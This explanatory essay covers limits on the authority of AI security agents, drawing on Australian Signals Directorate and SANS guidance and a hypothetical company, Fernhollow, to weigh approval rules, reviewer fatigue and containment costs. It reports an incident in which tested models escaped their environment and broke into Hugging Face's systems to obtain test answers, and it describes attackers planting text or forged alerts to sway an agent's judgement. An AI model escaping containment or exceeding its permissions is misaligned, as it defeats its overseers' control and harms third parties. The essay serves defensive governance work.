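In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies base limits on an agent's authority on the damage it could do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. They also say agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval. They recommend checkpoints before actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

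The agencies also want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that misjudges an action could also misjudge whether it needs approval.

An incident in July illustrates this advice. OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of several models with their usual safeguards switched off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, reached the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution to their test. The directorate concluded that agents could greatly help defenders, but that organisations should increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The incident supports arguments both for and against autonomy, because it shows how capable an attacker's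 agent could be and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may exceed its limits to finish it. Since the safeguards were off, however, it provides little evidence of how often a normally deployed agent would do so.

Taken literally, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would rule out most containment, because disconnecting almost any machine during an attack carries some risk. The guidance also recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. Stopping is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but the attack continues while a defensive agent waits for a person to respond.

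### Approval in advance

The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guide to AI in cyber defence has two rules that seem to conflict. The first requires human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". The second limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Blocking an address for an hour changes the firewall's state, so it appears to need approval under the first rule but not under the second.

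The rules are consistent if preapproval counts as approval. A person then authorises every action that changes a system, either at the time or in advance for a defined class of cases. The agent may act without approval at the time only if a person has already approved that kind of action, the action is narrow in scope, and the organisation can reverse it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide doesn't state that an agent may act without approval when a person has approved the response in advance, but its examples support this rule. The guide allows AI to run several response playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, it has the AI propose containment for a person to review. People have already approved the playbooks, but they haven't foreseen the uncertain cases clearly enough to approve a response.

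Preapproval provides more protection when the rule is precise. "The agent may contain threats" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a threat and how to contain it. A more useful rule for Fernhollow would be "The agent may isolate an office laptop if the laptop's security software and the identity provider both report an attack, up to a limit of three laptops at once." An administrator can test that rule before using it, and the connector can enforce the limit regardless of the model's output.

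The rule's evidence requirement is harder to enforce. Ordinary code can confirm that both systems raised an alert about the same laptop in the last ten minutes. If the rule instead said "when there is strong evidence of an attack", only the model could evaluate that condition, and planted text might cause it to conclude wrongly that the condition was met.

### How much a reviewer adds

Approval helps only if the reviewer notices bad requests. The Australian guide lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks, and advises buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Both that guide and the six-agency guidance recommend human approval, but they offer little evidence of how well it works, and neither measures how often reviewers approve harmful requests.

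An administrator who must approve every block may stop checking the requests carefully. In the earlier example, Fernhollow's agent confirmed about 30 alerts a day, 10 of which were false. If it had to ask before each block, an administrator would receive a request every 48 minutes on average, day and night, and should approve two out of three. At two minutes each, the reviews would take only an hour a day, but the requests would ruin her sleep. After a few weeks, she might approve them without reading the evidence. All 10 wrong blocks would then still happen, and the 20 correct ones would happen later than if the agent had acted alone.

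Reviewing all 1,020 original alerts at the same speed would take 34 hours of work a day. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) notes that a response team with too many reports may have to raise its threshold for reacting, and then misses real attacks. The paper recommends concentrating limited resources on the most damaging intrusions. This suggests that fewer approval requests might produce better decisions. If Fernhollow's agent can block ordinary addresses without approval but has to ask before touching the three essential machines, requests become rare enough for an administrator to take them seriously.

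Reviewers also need more than the agent's explanation, which may repeat a false diagnosis planted by an attacker. The Australian guide advises checking AI outputs against evidence and context before acting on them. Fernhollow's approval screen could show the original log lines beside the agent's summary, along with the machines and services the change would affect. This takes longer to read, which is another reason to ask for approval less often.

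An organisation can also test whether its reviewers catch bad requests. Fernhollow could occasionally insert a request that is clearly wrong, such as one to isolate the name server because of a single failed sign-in, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If the administrators approve eight out of ten such requests, the approval step adds delay but little protection. The test is imperfect because people who expect planted requests may read more carefully than they otherwise would.

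Finally, someone has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. An attacker who strikes at night can expect the agent to act without review if it is set to act after ten minutes of silence, or to wait until morning if it always needs an answer. Neither default suits every action, so Fernhollow could let the agent isolate a laptop after ten minutes but have it keep trying the second administrator before it isolates the payment server.

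### Comparing the cost of disruption with the damage averted

Lee and colleagues proposed a way to decide which intrusions to respond to. Their system estimates the damage an attack would do and the cost of responding. It responds if the damage is at least as great as the cost, and otherwise only records the attack.

The system estimated damage by multiplying the machine's importance by the severity of the type of attack. A firewall, router or name server scored 5 for importance, a mail or web server 4, a Unix workstation 2 and a Windows workstation 1. Denial of service had a base severity of 30, so it scored 150 against a firewall and 60 against a Unix workstation. Probing, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, had a base severity of only 2, while responding to it had an assigned cost of 5 or 7, so the system logged probes without responding to them.

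When the system responds to legitimate activity, the model also counts the resources used in the response plus a penalty for the disruption. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty could equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same resource, since a legitimate user may lose access in both cases.

The researchers tested the approach on 1998 traffic recorded from a simulated military network. Their best combination of detection rules achieved 95.8% of the saving possible with perfect detection when it used the cost comparison, and 78.5% when it responded to every intrusion it detected. Under the costs they had chosen, probing was the only category of attack that did too little harm to justify a response, so the improvement came from ignoring alerts about probes. They warned that the results depended on the mix of attacks in the data.

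This rule has no term for the probability that an alert is genuine. A common-sense extension adds one. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage the action would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the disruption. Acting costs *C* whether or not the attack is real, and doing nothing costs *pD* on average. The agent should therefore act when

$$pD > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{D}$$

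Suppose blocking an outside address for an hour costs Fernhollow £50 in lost orders and may avert £50,000 of damage. The agent should block the address if the probability of an attack is above 50 ÷ 50,000, or 0.1%. Isolating the payment server costs £200,000 and may avert £300,000 of damage, so the probability has to be above 200,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 67%.

The threshold for blocking addresses may be too low. Only 2% of Fernhollow's unreviewed alerts are genuine, but that is 20 times the threshold, so the rule would approve all thousand wrong blocks a day, at a cost of £50,000. The threshold assumes that blocking a hostile connection averts £50,000 of damage on average. If most hostile connections are crude probes that would have failed anyway, the average might be £500, which raises the threshold to 10%. The unreviewed alerts would then fall below it, while the alerts that the model has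 confirmed, about two thirds of which are genuine, would still pass. Lee and colleagues used the worst-case damage when deciding whether to respond, which can justify almost any cheap action even when the probability of that damage is tiny.

For the payment server, two thirds is almost exactly the threshold, and the estimates are far too rough for the calculation to decide whether to isolate it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that putting a number on every factor is usually misleading, because some harms can't be expressed in money. They recommend comparing relative sizes instead. On that basis, the less disruptive block is easy to justify if the attack looks serious, but isolating the payment server is a close decision that a person should review.

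The formula also compares acting with never acting, but the agent can act first and ask immediately afterwards. Suppose the £200,000 is the cost of isolating the payment server for a full day, spread evenly, and an administrator will answer within half an hour. A mistaken isolation that she reverses after half an hour costs about £4,200. If the attacker would do all £300,000 of damage within that half hour, the threshold for acting first falls to 1.4%. But if the damage would also build up evenly over a day, the attacker would do only £6,250 of it in half an hour, and the threshold stays at 67%.

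Temporary containment without approval is therefore most valuable when the attacker can do most of the harm before anyone answers, as with a quick theft of customer data. It is less valuable against a mining program that wastes electricity at a steady rate. The calculation holds only if the administrator can undo the isolation promptly. If the agent has locked her out, the cost of a mistake rises back towards £200,000.

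### When an attacker can change the estimate

The rule works best when the suspected attacker cannot influence the evidence. An attacker who can send traffic or write text that reaches the logs can change *p*. For example, forged alerts might raise an agent's estimate of the chance of an attack on the payment server from 20% to 80%. The agent would then isolate the server and Fernhollow would lose £200,000, while the attacker might have spent very little. A false explanation for a real attack can also lower the estimate so far that the agent does not respond.

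Checking the agent's past estimates doesn't solve this. Fernhollow might find that eight in ten alerts rated at 80% were real attacks, but that record comes from months in which nobody was trying to produce such a rating. Once an attacker knows roughly which evidence triggers isolation, an 80% rating may be far from accurate.

An action can be useless even when the agent correctly estimates *p*. When an attacker sends hostile packets under a customer's address, *p* is high because an attack is in progress. But blocking the customer doesn't stop the attacker, so *D* is close to zero. An agent that estimates only whether an attack is happening won't detect that the block is useless.

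The rule also applies to each action separately, so it doesn't account for their combined cost. In the earlier example of forged addresses, the attacker provoked 4,950 blocks. At £50 each, they would cost Fernhollow £247,500, more than it would lose from a day without the payment server.

A limit on the total number of blocks helps because it doesn't depend on the estimate. Fernhollow's agent normally makes about 30 blocks a day. If the connector allowed 100 before requiring approval, an attacker could cause at most £5,000 of disruption before a person got involved. The attacker could still use up the allowance so that the agent needs approval to respond to the real attack. Fernhollow would probably accept that, since 100 blocks in a night would already be a good reason to wake someone.

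Requiring approval for highly disruptive actions is safer, however confident the agent is. The six-agency guidance implies this by leaving people to decide when approval is needed. An agent that calculates its own confidence and acts alone above 67% is partly making that decision itself. Anyone who can raise its confidence can then remove the approval step on the machines where it matters most.

### Authority that agents earn and can lose

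Organisations can usually require approval for some of an agent's actions and not others. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends recording these decisions in a table it calls the Security Autonomy Matrix, which has one row for each type of security work in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

It divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, because mistakes of each kind have different consequences. An organisation may be able to undo a wrong change, for example, but it can't unsend a message. For each kind of action, the organisation chooses one of five levels of autonomy. Three match steps on the ladder described earlier, namely Advisory (recommending), Supervised (acting after approval) and Independent (acting alone). The other two are Manual, where a person does all the work, and Conditional, where the AI acts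 within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.

SANS regards the step from Supervised to Conditional as the largest increase in authority, because the agent then acts for the first time without someone approving each action. An organisation should allow this only if it can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. It can sometimes meet this condition by making the action safer. In SANS's example, an agent that removes phishing emails moves them to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them. An administrator can then restore a legitimate message removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

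Five classes of action are too coarse for containment, since isolating a laptop and isolating the payment server would both count as writing. Fernhollow would have to separate its grants by target as well, perhaps like this:

| Action | Level | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Conditional | One hour, up to 100 a day, nothing on the never-block list |
| Isolate an office laptop | Conditional | Two sources of evidence, up to three laptops at once |
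| Disable a staff account | Supervised | Administrators' and emergency accounts excluded |
| Isolate one of the three essential machines | Supervised | Approval screen shows which services would stop |
| Edit an access policy | Supervised | Test on a small group first |

These limits would leave the agent with much less autonomy than it has now.

Under the SANS scheme, an agent gains autonomy through its track record. It might start at Supervised and move up after a period of good decisions. The six-agency guidance similarly recommends phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access.

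A track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the administrators approve 30 laptop isolations and all prove correct. An agent with a true error rate of 10% would still have about a 4% chance of getting 30 right in a row (0.9³⁰), so the record is strong evidence only against error rates of about 10% or more. To show with similar confidence that the rate is under 1%, Fernhollow would need about 300 isolations without a mistake, which might take a small company years. As with Rogers' upgrades, success with laptops is little evidence of how the agent would do with the payment server, and Fernhollow may never isolate that server often enough to find out.

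Every grant in the SANS scheme also has an expiry date, so someone has to review the evidence again even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. A significant change to the agent's model should reopen the decision before that date, because the authority was granted on the basis of the previous version. Fernhollow should make expired grants fall back to Supervised, since an agent that stopped working when its grant expired would leave the company unprotected until somebody noticed.

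The organisation can also withdraw a grant of authority early. SANS suggests that it could reduce the phishing agent's autonomy if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. Such a trigger counts only the mistakes that people notice, so it would miss a wrongly blocked customer who goes elsewhere without complaining. An attacker could also weaken the defence by provoking two obvious mistakes shortly before the real attack. A person should therefore investigate the cause of the mistakes before making the reduction permanent.

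The six-agency guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person approve high-stakes ones as well. Approval by a second agent is attractive for isolating laptops because that agent can answer in seconds at any hour. But unless the two agents use different evidence, both may accept the same false explanation planted by an attacker.

### Who answers for a mistake

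The Australian guide says accountability for outcomes should remain with the human cyber defender. This prevents an organisation from blaming the software, but it doesn't identify which person is accountable. If Fernhollow's agent isolates the payment server on the busiest day of the year, those who could be held accountable include the administrator on call, the managers who gave the agent its authority and the vendor that built it.

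The six-agency guidance recommends that organisations set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. It also warns that responsibility may be hard to trace when several agents contribute to a decision. For example, one may gather the evidence, another write the diagnosis and a third make the change. Agents can act differently on identical instructions, so rerunning the case may not reproduce a mistake. The organisation therefore needs to record, at the time, what each agent read and requested, which rule or person allowed each request, and what changed.

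With that record, the company can hold responsible whoever made the decision that allowed the action. If an administrator approved the isolation after seeing the evidence, she should answer for her judgement. If the agent acted under a preapproved rule, whoever approved the rule should answer for its scope. It would be unfair to blame an administrator for an action she had no chance to stop, or for approving one of 30 requests that the company expected her to approve overnight.

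Vendors share some of the responsibility, but the Australian guide leaves customers to establish how much. It suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error, and how they identify, investigate and correct such errors. Fernhollow's contract should state who is accountable, including who pays for orders lost before anyone reverses an action. A promise that every action is reversible doesn't cover those losses. Fernhollow's managers have let the agent take all four actions without approval, and they would have to answer for that decision.
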